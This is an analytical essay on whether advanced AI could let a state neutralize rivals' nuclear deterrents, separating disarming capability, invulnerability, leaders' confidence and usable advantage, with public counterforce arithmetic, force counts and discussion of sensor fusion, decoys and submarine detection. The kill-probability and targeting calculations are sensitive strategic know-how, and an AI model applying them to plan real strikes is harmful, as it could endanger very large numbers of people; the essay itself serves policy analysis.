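# Disarming capability, invulnerability and usable advantage in claims that AI would end nuclear deterrence

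## Nuclear retaliation and the four claims about AI

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It limits what even a very strong state can force on a nuclear-armed rival. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI could remove this limit. They argue that a state could neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

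"Neutralize" can mean four things: that a state could destroy most of a rival's nuclear force, that it could strike and be safe from retaliation, that its leaders could be sure of this safety and the rival could believe in it, or that the state could gain something by striking or threatening to strike. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another because of how the threat of retaliation works.

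### How retaliation deters

Suppose two states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons, and A's leaders are considering an attack. If A destroys B's cities, B can destroy A's. A's leaders hold back if they expect this retaliation and think nothing they could win is worth it. B needs little information to keep up the threat, because cities don't move. Leitenberg (2026), in a text that dates from 1985, points out that large urban areas are a nearly constant set of targets, so planners can fairly easily work out the damage a given arsenal would do.

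But A could first attack B's missiles, bombers and submarines, and the command system B would use to order them to fire, instead of B's cities. Strategists call this counterforce. If a counterforce attack worked completely, B could not carry out its threat to retaliate. B's protection therefore depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

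Many well-informed people missed this distinction in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the American research institute RAND, criticized an example by the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere imagined ten thousand Russian warheads, with a missile for each, against ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, and thought that even then only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the crater itself, he estimated that the chance of one surviving was about one in a million. The number of weapons that B owns before the attack may be a poor guide to the number it can use afterwards.

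Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

- It has to run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents.
- It has to survive the attack.
- Somebody has to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
- The weapons have to reach enemy territory.
- They have to get past the enemy's active defences, such as fighters and anti-missile systems.
- They have to destroy the target even if people have taken shelter or left.

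A weapon that fails at any one of these is useless for retaliation, and weapons that do well at one often do badly at another. Wohlstetter expected the Polaris missile submarines, which the United States was then building, to survive well because they move and hide, but to receive orders poorly because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

This is why most nuclear states that can afford it keep several kinds of weapon. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move around, while Britain relies on submarines alone, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Silos are hard to destroy but easy to find, while trucks and submarines are hard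 to find but easy to destroy once found. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground but can take off if there is warning of an attack. An attacker who has solved one of these problems has made only limited progress on the others, and has to solve them all at once.

When both sides have forces that would survive an attack, each can destroy the other's society whoever goes first. This is called mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe it as a condition the two superpowers found themselves in and hoped to escape, not a strategy they chose. The wish to escape mutual vulnerability is much older than the present interest in AI. Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme.

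Deterrence of this kind doesn't end conflict between nuclear states. In an essay included in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict in the pre-nuclear world to wrestling, where size and strength decide, and nuclear conflict to an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more about the stakes can outbid a far richer one. He gives the example of North Korea. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but this hasn't noticeably helped it make the Kim regime stop its weapons programme. If AI could take away the weaker side's ability to threaten nuclear escalation, size and strength would decide such conflicts again. This is roughly why the question matters so much to people who write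 about an AI race.

### Unacceptable damage

Much of the argument depends on the phrase "unacceptable damage", which Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, made official. In *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defined an assured-destruction capability as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He defined unacceptable damage as damage so great that the aggressor's society would no longer be viable in twentieth-century terms.

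During 1963 McNamara turned abruptly from plans that avoided Soviet cities to a threat of certain destruction. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter in the history *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, traces the turn to a worry that talk of damage limitation was confusing the message of deterrence. Damage limitation means reducing the harm from retaliation without eliminating it, but the aim never quite went away. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of his views, still pairs the ability to destroy the attacker with forces that could limit the damage if deterrence failed.

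McNamara first defined unacceptable damage as the loss of 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy. He later lowered it to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, called the later figure a judgment that the secretary reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of the official history of American foreign policy, reproduces their account and the office's calculations. The office calculated that 100 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would raise these shares to 21 percent and 72 percent, and each warhead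 beyond that would add less and less.

So the threshold sits about where the curve starts to flatten, probably by design. The Air Force wanted many more missiles, and McNamara kept asking his adviser William Kaufmann what the ceiling was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes the percentages as arbitrary assumptions that McNamara and his staff made to say how much was enough. The percentages settled an argument about American budgets, and it is hard to read them as an estimate of what Soviet leaders would have risked.

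Wohlstetter had already considered deterrence from the attacker's side. He thought the claim that nuclear war meant "extinction" for the aggressor badly needed analysis. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. In some plausible circumstances, he argued, Soviet leaders might expect to lose considerably fewer than that in a nuclear war they began. They might also fear that waiting would bring a disastrous defeat in a war on the periphery, revolt in the satellite states or an American attack. Deterrence, he wrote, "is a matter of comparative risks." RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) similarly argues that the prospect of ten million Russian dead might fail to deter an attack if not striking looked worse.

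Unacceptable damage has no fixed size and is best understood as the loss that a given decision-maker will not risk for a given prize. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treats the ability to destroy some of an attacker's cities as enough to make a state dangerous to invade, which is far less than McNamara required. Wohlstetter allowed for leaders who would accept more than ten million deaths. An AI system that reduced retaliation from two hundred warheads to five would make the attacker safe by the higher standards but leave it exposed by Fearon's.

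### The splendid first strike

A "splendid first strike" is a first strike that leaves the victim with no nuclear weapon it can use. Strategists usually credit the phrase to Herman Kahn, a colleague of Wohlstetter's at RAND who later co-founded the Hudson Institute. According to the institute's *Herman Kahn*, his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, so many people outside the profession first met these ideas in the book.

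*The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) separates three kinds of deterrence. A state can deter a direct attack on itself. It can use strategic threats to deter other extreme provocations, such as an invasion of its allies. And it can deter smaller aggression by making clear that limited responses would take away the gain. Kahn wanted the ability to strike first for the second kind. That kind is difficult because the state is threatening to start a nuclear war, and nobody will believe the threat if carrying it out would be suicide.

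He illustrated this with Berlin in an essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Suppose that the United States can reliably punish an attack on its own territory but has done nothing to make the consequences of striking first bearable. The Russians gradually increase pressure on Berlin. American negotiators hint at a very violent response but are afraid to specify it, because no specific threat would be credible. To make a threat credible, the United States would need to be able to strike first and survive the retaliation, and the Russians would need to know that.

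In this one setting, the destruction of the enemy's weapons, the attacker's survival, the enemy's belief and the political payoff all occur together, which may be why later writers treat them as one. Kahn was more careful. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, he wrote that most postures short of automatic mutual annihilation give "an advantage in striking first." Such an advantage is much less than safety, because a state can be better off for having struck first and still be in ruins.

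In 1967, McNamara pointed out a similar ambiguity in the term "first-strike capability". It could mean simply the ability to attack first, which any nuclear state has, but people normally used it to mean the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces. He asked his audience to understand it in the second sense.

### Three ways AI might undo retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy name three ways a state could undermine a rival's second strike, and most discussions of AI use some version of the same list.

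- AI could combine data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to find all of B's weapons, so that A could destroy them at once.
- AI could help A to disable B's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack and pass launch orders, so that the surviving weapons never fire.
- AI could improve missile defence until it stopped whatever B managed to launch.

These are three of Wohlstetter's hurdles seen from the other side: surviving the attack, getting the order through, and penetrating defences. If A can stop everything at one of them, it doesn't need the other two. If it can stop only part of B's force at each, the parts multiply:

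weapons that arrive = weapons B owns × share that survive × share that get an order × share that get through

In an invented example, B has 300 warheads. A destroys 90 percent of them, has an even chance of cutting off the launch order, and shoots down half of whatever B launches. On average, 7.5 warheads arrive. But cutting off the order would probably stop B from launching any of its surviving warheads, so A's leaders would face an even chance of no retaliation and an even chance of fifteen warheads, which they could judge very differently from another strike with the same average.

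### The four claims

With this in place, the four meanings of "neutralize" can have exact statements.

1. Disarming capability: A can destroy or disable at least a share *f* of B's nuclear force.
2. Invulnerability: after striking, A suffers less than unacceptable damage, counting every weapon, every delivery route and every side effect.
3. Confidence and belief: A's leaders are confident that the strike would work and, separately, B's leaders think it likely that A could disarm them.
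4. Usable advantage: A would strike, or A can gain something by threatening to.

Other writers have already made some of these distinctions. McNamara asked for a retaliatory force that was both actual and credible, which is the defender's version of the difference between capability and belief. Lalwani and Winter-Levy ask separately whether the technical capabilities would turn into geopolitical dominance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders believe about it.

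Each of the four claims leaves out details needed to judge it. "AI will allow a disarming strike", for example, is neither true nor false until the target state is specified. A method for tracking trucks would matter a great deal to a state that keeps its missiles on trucks, but not at all to Britain, which keeps its missiles on submarines. Disarming a state with a few dozen weapons is also a different problem from disarming one with thousands.

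The date matters because forces change, sometimes quickly. In 1958 Wohlstetter could argue that the American deterrent, which consisted mostly of bombers, might fail at critical points in the coming decade. By September 1967 McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers, and he saw no foreseeable danger of a Soviet first-strike capability. Surprises can also favour the attacker. In a 1956 assessment of the balance, the Nobel-winning physicist Patrick Blackett thought it fairly safe to disregard the possibility of a secret device that would change everything, and he judged it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb would fit on an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter reported that within two years it was widely known that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads.

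Warning can affect how much of a nuclear force survives an attack more than any sensor can. Many people in the 1950s believed that a third of the American bomber force was always in the air and ready for combat. Wohlstetter found that each bomber flew 31 hours per month, about 4 percent of the time, and that some of those planes carried no bombs. An attack without warning would have caught nearly all the bombers on the ground, whereas a few hours' notice might have let many escape. With minutes of notice, a state can also launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, so that the attacker's missiles hit empty silos. An estimate of *f* therefore means little unless it includes an assumption about warning and alert.

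Each claim involves probability in a different way. Geist and Lohn recount an observation by Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the Cold War, that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95 percent to feel reassured. The same logic applies to an attacker. A 90 percent chance of preventing retaliation would be an impressive technical achievement, but it would still leave a 10 percent chance of retaliation. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the last variable, the prize. A leader who wants a trade concession will judge the risk differently from one who expects to lose a war next week.

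### How the claims come apart

McNamara's figures roughly illustrate disarming capability without invulnerability. He put the American alert forces at more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and calculated that 400 of them, if delivered, would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet strike that destroyed 80 percent of the 2,200 would have left 440. One that destroyed 90 percent would have left 220, which by the Systems Analysis Office's numbers would still have killed about a fifth of the population if they all reached their targets, enough to meet McNamara's standard. With a smaller arsenal of 20 warheads, B would have only two left after losing 90 percent.

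Invulnerability doesn't require disarming capability either. If A cannot find any of B's launchers but has a defence that stops everything B can send, A is safe even though B is fully armed. Shelters could also make A less vulnerable without disarming B. In one of Wohlstetter's examples, five half-megaton weapons would be expected to destroy half the population of an unprotected city of 900,000. With strong blast shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand.

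Suppose both claims are true. A's AI system has the correct position of every weapon B owns, and a strike tomorrow would succeed with no retaliation. Nobody in A can rehearse the strike, so when the president asks how the engineers know it would work, they produce simulations. The president remembers other confident briefings, puts the chance of success at perhaps 60 percent, and doesn't order the strike, though it would have worked. Lalwani raises a real version of this problem when she asks whether an American president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's weapons are. A's leaders could also make the opposite error and be certain of success because they have never heard of the six warheads that B keeps in a mine.

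The attacker's confidence and the rival's belief are also independent. If A finds B's submarines and keeps the discovery secret, A's leaders may be confident while B's leaders still believe their submarines are safe. A could then strike, but it could hardly coerce B, because B would have no reason to take the threat seriously.

B can believe that A has the capability when A does not. Suppose that a company in A announces a superintelligent system, and B's generals conclude that their submarines are now visible. They are wrong, because the system has never had useful sonar data. B still puts its missiles on launch on warning, gives field commanders authority to fire, and softens its position in a border dispute. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking and targeting system only has to look capable to be destabilizing, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

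Usable advantage doesn't follow even if all the earlier claims are true. Suppose state A can disarm state B completely and would be safe afterwards, and both governments know it. A demands fishing rights. B refuses because it doesn't think A's leaders would kill a million people over fish, and B is right. A's superiority gets it nothing in this dispute, though it might get A a lot in a dispute that A's leaders would plausibly fight over.

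The last claim can be true even when the others are false. Suppose A cannot disarm B, but B's leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that it can. When A demands that they leave an uninhabited reef, they do, because they would rather give it up than live with that risk. A has gained something from their doubt. Or suppose A and B are already at war, and A's leaders know a strike would miss part of B's force but think B is about to launch everything it has. They may strike first, expecting to lose several cities, because they expect to lose more if they wait.

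## The ability to destroy most of a rival's nuclear force

Nobody has tried to destroy another country's nuclear arsenal, so analysts use models to estimate what a strike would do. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 published models of American and Soviet strikes on each other's forces, and believed a larger number were classified. A typical model starts with the chance that one warhead destroys one target and scales this up to the whole force.

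### From one warhead to a whole force

The standard target is a missile in a silo, an underground concrete launcher that can withstand anything but a very close explosion. Two distances matter. The lethal radius is how close a given warhead has to explode to destroy the missile. The circular error probable (CEP) is the median miss distance: half of the warheads land closer to the aim point than this, and half land farther away. If misses scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern that is the same in every direction, the chance of missing by more than a distance r is 0.5^((r/CEP)²). Setting r equal to the CEP gives one half, as it should. The missile survives if the warhead misses by more than the lethal radius, so

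single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

In an example from Scientific American (1983), a half-megaton warhead has to explode within about 300 metres of an American Minuteman silo to destroy the missile. The formula gives a 16 percent chance of success with a CEP of 600 metres, 50 percent with 300 metres and 94 percent with 150 metres.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP does as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The defender can reduce the lethal radius by hardening the silo. In Leitenberg's example, a moderately accurate missile does well against a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably loses that capability if the silo is hardened to 2,000. Pressure close to an explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so this hardening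 would cut the lethal radius by almost half. A warhead with a 90 percent chance of destroying the old silo would have a bit under a 50 percent chance against the new one.

Missiles also fail, attackers can send several warheads, and they may not know where the target is. With these added,

chance of destroying one weapon = L × (1 − (1 − R × K)^n)

Here K is the single-shot kill probability, R is the chance that the missile and warhead work, n is the number of warheads sent, and L is the chance that the attacker knows where the target weapon is when the warheads arrive. Suppose R is 0.9, K is 0.94 and L is 1. One warhead then has an 85 percent chance of destroying the weapon, and two have a 98 percent chance. But if L is 0.5, no number of warheads aimed at known locations can raise the chance of destroying it above 50 percent. L is close to 1 for silos, so arguments about them are mostly about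 accuracy and the number of warheads, while arguments about submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are mostly about L.

The formula overstates the attacker's chances of success in several ways. It treats warhead failures as independent, but if the attacker has a silo's coordinates slightly wrong, or if all the fuzes share a defect, both warheads will fail together. The CEP measures scatter around the average point of impact, which may not be the target. The first explosion can also destroy or deflect the warheads that follow it, which planners call fratricide. Leitenberg devotes a chapter to constraints like these, and thinks most reported estimates of a Soviet strike on American silos greatly exaggerated the losses.

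From 1969, American officials and analysts warned repeatedly that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of the land-based American missiles, a danger that became known as the "window of vulnerability". In 1983 the Reagan administration in effect accepted it. According to *In defense of silo-based ICBMs*, a 2021 post on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Soviet missiles could not have destroyed more than about 20 percent of the Minuteman silos in the 1970s, and could not hope to destroy more than half until the 1980s. If that is right, the early warnings came about a decade before the capability.

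### An example with 300 weapons

Suppose B owns 300 nuclear weapons, each in a separate place, and A knows where they all are. A aims two warheads at each weapon, 600 in total. Each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, counting both reliability and accuracy, so each weapon survives with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and on average 3 of the 300 survive.

This is an excellent disarming capability. The number of survivors would vary, but if the failures really are independent, the chance that A destroys less than 95 percent of the force is well below one in a million. (Whether A could count on nothing surviving is another question, with a much less comfortable answer.)

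Now suppose that 30 of the 300 weapons are missiles on trucks, that B has had enough warning to send the trucks out of their garrisons, and that A has a 50% chance of finding each one. About 3 of the 270 fixed weapons survive, along with about 15 of those on trucks. The total rises from 3 to 18, even though A's warheads are as good as before and nine-tenths of B's force hasn't moved. A few weapons that are hard to find can make up most of the survivors.

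The result also depends on whether "weapon" means a missile or a warhead. If each of B's 300 weapons is a missile with ten warheads, three surviving missiles can deliver thirty warheads. According to the post on silo-based missiles, this made multiple warheads a sensible choice for the Soviet Union, because a state that expects only a handful of its heavy missiles to survive would want each of them to carry ten warheads.

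### The Lieber and Press models

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known public case that disarming strikes are again possible. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they used a simple nuclear exchange model to argue that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, by which they meant that it could conceivably disarm the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China with a first strike. The American arsenal had steadily improved since the Cold War, while Russia's had eroded and China was modernizing very slowly.

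Critics mostly challenged the assumptions about hiding. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Open to question* (2006) accepted that Russia's land-based force might shrink to 150 missiles by about 2010. But it expected roughly half of these to be on trucks, which "if operated properly, would have a good chance of surviving". Lieber and Press had discounted the trucks because they rarely went on patrol. *Open to question* replied that outsiders knew very little about these patrols. The survival of about 75 missiles therefore depended on a Russian routine that American academics couldn't observe and that Russia could change with an order. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear analyst, objected more generally that Lieber and Press had neglected uncertainty and assumed perfect American intelligence, which in the formula means setting L to 1. That is defensible for trucks parked in a known garrison, but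 it is a very large assumption for a force on alert.

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press moved from one balance of forces to a general trend, arguing that technology is undermining both hardening and concealment, the main ways states have protected their weapons. According to their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. The increase came from better missile guidance and more accurate measurement of the submarine's own position. If the single-shot formula accounts for the whole change, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP grew about fivefold.

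Their example of a large arsenal is 200 hardened silos. Applying the two percentages to it, and treating failures as independent, gives these expected survivors:

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos surviving at 9 percent | Silos surviving at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

At the 1985 rate, an attacker would need 57 warheads per silo, or 11,400 in all, to bring the expected number of surviving silos below one, and fratricide alone would rule out such an attack. At the later rate, it would need three per silo, or 600 in all.

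Other evidence supports the claim about silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* describes a new fuze for submarine warheads that adjusts the height of the explosion to compensate for errors in range. The paper estimates that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hard targets rose from about 20 percent to all of them within a decade. Snyder (2024) sees less change overall but agrees that better accuracy has kept making silos less survivable. Neither the fuze nor the gains in accuracy required advanced AI.

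The evidence about concealment is thinner. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center summary cites the better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that have appeared since, but still calls finding concealed forces "a major challenge". Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied in *New Era or New Error?* that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for doubting the survivability of American missile submarines. This seems a fair complaint, because the rise from 9 to 90 percent is a rise in R × K and is not evidence about L for a submarine.

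### Wu's model of China, and the effect of warning

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified exchange model to estimate whether China could have retaliated if the Soviet Union had struck in 1984, or the United States in 2000 or 2010. It concludes that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured".

Wu and the Americans he criticized agree that a small arsenal can be very vulnerable on paper. Lieber and Press drew conclusions about American primacy from this, while Wu concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. In a summary of the same work, Wu (2019) writes that China chose to have a weak force, putting political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability and relying partly on the nuclear taboo, the strong international norm against using nuclear weapons. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push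 China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

Any such estimate depends heavily on when the attack comes. Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats a strike "out of the blue" in peacetime as the most feasible kind. Russia and China both keep their mobile launchers in garrisons then, and most nuclear states with missile submarines have only a fraction of them at sea. The attacker would have to find a few submarines and hit everything else at known locations before B could fire. Missiles from submarines near B's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that B's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

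The attacker loses most of this advantage in a crisis, when B's trucks leave their garrisons, more of its submarines go to sea, and its bombers get ready to take off. With the same weapons and sensors, the attacker might therefore be able to destroy 99 percent of B's force on an ordinary day but much less of it during a confrontation, which is also when the attacker's leaders are most likely to be considering a strike.

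Keeping missiles on alert also raises the number of warheads an attacker needs. According to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, if American missiles were off alert, Russia could fire one wave at their silos, use satellites to see which survived, and fire again at those. If the missiles are ready to launch, Russia can't risk waiting and has to send the extra warheads at the start. Suppose there are 400 silos and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the one it targets. In a two-wave attack, Russia fires 400 warheads, leaving 80 silos intact, then fires 80 more, leaving 16. Getting the same result in a single wave takes two warheads per silo, or 800 instead of 480, and many of the silos might already be empty when the warheads arrive.

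### How large the forces are

The published counts are all somewhat dated, but the rough sizes are clear.

- **United States:** about 1,660 deployed strategic weapons, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). Kristensen (2023) counts 400 missiles in silos and 14 submarines that carry up to 280 missiles.
- **Russia:** 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 2,000 shorter-range ones, according to Cotton, in *Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*. Its 310 land-based intercontinental missiles can carry up to 1,200 warheads. These figures date from before February 2026, when the New START treaty, which limited deployed strategic warheads on both sides, was due to expire.
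- **China:** more than 300 new silos under construction in three fields. In 2023 the US Department of Defense expected the Chinese stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, about four times its size a decade earlier.

A superpower that wants to disarm one rival must also consider the other. Two warheads for each of Russia's 310 land-based missiles and each of 300 Chinese silos would use 1,220 of America's 1,660 deployed weapons. The remaining 440 would have to cover submarine ports, bomber bases, command posts and any mobile missiles that need more than two warheads, leaving little for anything else. Three warheads per target would require 1,830 weapons, more than the United States has deployed. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks the present force probably can't cover all the new Chinese targets. It estimates the United States could deploy about 2,200 weapons by putting more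 warheads on existing missiles.

The same arithmetic applies to Russia. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulations of Russian attacks that send one, two or three warheads to each of the 400 American silos. Sending two per silo would use about half of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and would not hit any submarines at sea. Better AI cannot change these totals quickly, though it could reduce the number of warheads wasted on empty locations.

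### What AI could change

AI could raise L by making better use of the data that sensors already collect and by helping engineers build more and better sensors.

A search for mobile launchers illustrates the first of these. Suppose that B has 100 launchers on its roads, among 100,000 ordinary trucks of about the same size. A's image-recognition software correctly identifies 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 percent of the ordinary trucks for launchers. Despite these low error rates, it flags 1,000 ordinary trucks along with 95 launchers. If A adds a second source, such as intercepted radio signals, with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes, and keeps only the vehicles that both sources flag, the list shrinks to about 90 launchers and 10 ordinary trucks. This is called sensor fusion. Human analysts can do it for a few suspicious vehicles, while an AI system might do it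 for a whole country every few minutes.

The time between A's last look at a mobile launcher and the warhead's arrival matters because the launcher can move. At 40 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after a quarter of an hour, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, A needs at least 11 warheads to cover the smaller area and about 180 to cover the larger one. Real launchers may have to stay near roads, which would reduce the area A has to cover. Faster analysis would shorten the delay, so it could save A many warheads.

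*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses drones that would watch mobile launchers continuously and algorithms that would merge their data with other intelligence in near real time. It also suggests that sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could warn of passing submarines. AI could also recognize faint signals and suggest where to search. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to build large ocean datasets and use them to train systems that would outperform people at tracking.

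For submarines the hard part is the size of the ocean. Analysts of antisubmarine warfare often use a simple formula for random search:

chance of finding a submarine = 1 − e^(−area swept/area where it could be)

A fleet of 1,000 underwater drones, each moving at 10 kilometres per hour and able to detect a submarine 5 kilometres away on either side, would sweep 2.4 million square kilometres a day. If a submarine could be anywhere in an area of 1 million square kilometres, the chance that a drone would pass close enough to detect it during the day is about 91 percent. AI could increase the detection range by picking quieter sounds out of the noise, and could let a navy run the drones without a separate crew for each. But a detection at noon is of little use for a strike at midnight unless something follows the submarine, and A has to know where all the submarines are at the same time.

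Pimpale puts more weight on engineering, arguing that the necessary satellites, interceptors and guidance systems mostly rely on known technology but are too expensive or too slow to build in sufficient numbers. On this account, AI that automated much of the design, software and integration work could reduce the cost by orders of magnitude. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and doesn't require superintelligence. Pimpale concedes that at some point better AI stops speeding up the work, because the project is waiting for people to run physical experiments.

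In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are affiliated with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, argue that when a solution is easy to check, it makes sense to let AI try thousands of ideas that each have only a tiny chance of working. One of their examples is new methods for identifying undersea vehicles, but these may be harder to check. A can test a detection method on its own submarines, but it has no easy way of checking that the method works on B's.

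The evidence that AI has already changed any of this is weak. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that there isn't enough evidence to assess AI's effect empirically. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that public silence isn't reassuring, because a country that made such a breakthrough would try to hide it. AI has improved a great deal since then, but there still seems to be no published test in which an AI system tracked a deployed missile submarine or a dispersed force of launchers. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody outside government can say how much they have changed L.

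### How the defender can hide better

B can counter sensor fusion with decoys. Fusion worked in the truck example because ordinary trucks aren't designed to look like launchers. Suppose B builds nine decoys for each of its 100 launchers, and half of the decoys fool both of A's sources. A's list of about 100 vehicles grows to about 550, of which 90 are real. At two warheads each, A now needs 1,100 warheads for this one part of B's force. If A improved its sensors, B would need better decoys, with the right heat, radar reflection and radio traffic, and perhaps escort vehicles too. Convincing decoys might eventually cost too much, but they don't need working nuclear missiles inside.

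Netting and tunnels reduce the chance that A sees the real launchers. Nets can hide a vehicle from cameras and absorb or scatter radar waves. A also loses track of a launcher that stops under cover and has to recognize it again when it comes out, perhaps along with several decoys that entered the same tunnel. Pimpale expects satellites and AI to find most dispersed launchers, but accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

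Jamming works against radar satellites because the satellite has to pick up a faint echo of a signal that has travelled to the ground and back. A jammer on the ground sends its signal only one way, so it can drown out the echo with fairly little power. A can infer from the jamming that B is hiding something in the area, but B can counter this by also jamming many places where it has no launchers.

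At sea, the oldest countermeasure is a quieter submarine. If B's submarines become quiet enough to halve the detection range, each of the 1,000 drones sweeps half as much water, and the daily chance of finding a submarine falls from 91 to 70 percent. A would need another 1,000 drones to restore the original chance. Fixed sensors lose more coverage, because each one covers a circle, and halving the radius leaves a quarter of the area. B could also give its submarines longer-range missiles, so that they can hide in a larger area or stay close to home, where its own navy can protect them.

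None of these measures has to work perfectly, because A has to succeed against nearly all of B's weapons at once. In the 300-weapon example, making a tenth of B's force findable only half the time raised the expected number of surviving weapons from 3 to 18. B can also use AI to test its decoys against recognition software like the kind A probably uses. But if B is years behind in AI, it may not be able to guess what A's system can detect, and its decoys could be useless without B knowing it.

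### Whether adaptation keeps up

Most published estimates compare an attacker's future technology with a defender's present force. The Cold War suggests that this is risky. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's recollection that in 1962 the Soviet Union had only 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons against about 2,000 American ones. By 1973 it had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles, though they were still inaccurate and poorly protected. From the mid-1970s the United States lost much of its ability to destroy Soviet forces because the Soviet Union had built more missiles, put several warheads on many of them and hardened its silos.

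China may be doing something similar now. Defense Priorities (2022) interprets China's buildup as an attempt to secure its second strike and avoid coercion by the United States, especially over Taiwan. *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, by Cunningham and Fravel, quotes Lieber and Press's 2006 prediction that growing American capabilities would push Russia and China to make their forces less vulnerable in peacetime, with larger arsenals among the likely steps. Such responses could help to explain why a model that was right about the forces of 2006 is wrong about those of 2026.

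AI might break this pattern by making the attacker faster. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning relies on two clocks, one for building weapons and one for scientific progress, which used to run roughly in step. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI finds a new way to detect submarines in 2029, a navy can't respond with a new submarine before about 2040. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could break out in 2 to 5 years, and expects it to respond to countermeasures faster than the defender can invent them.

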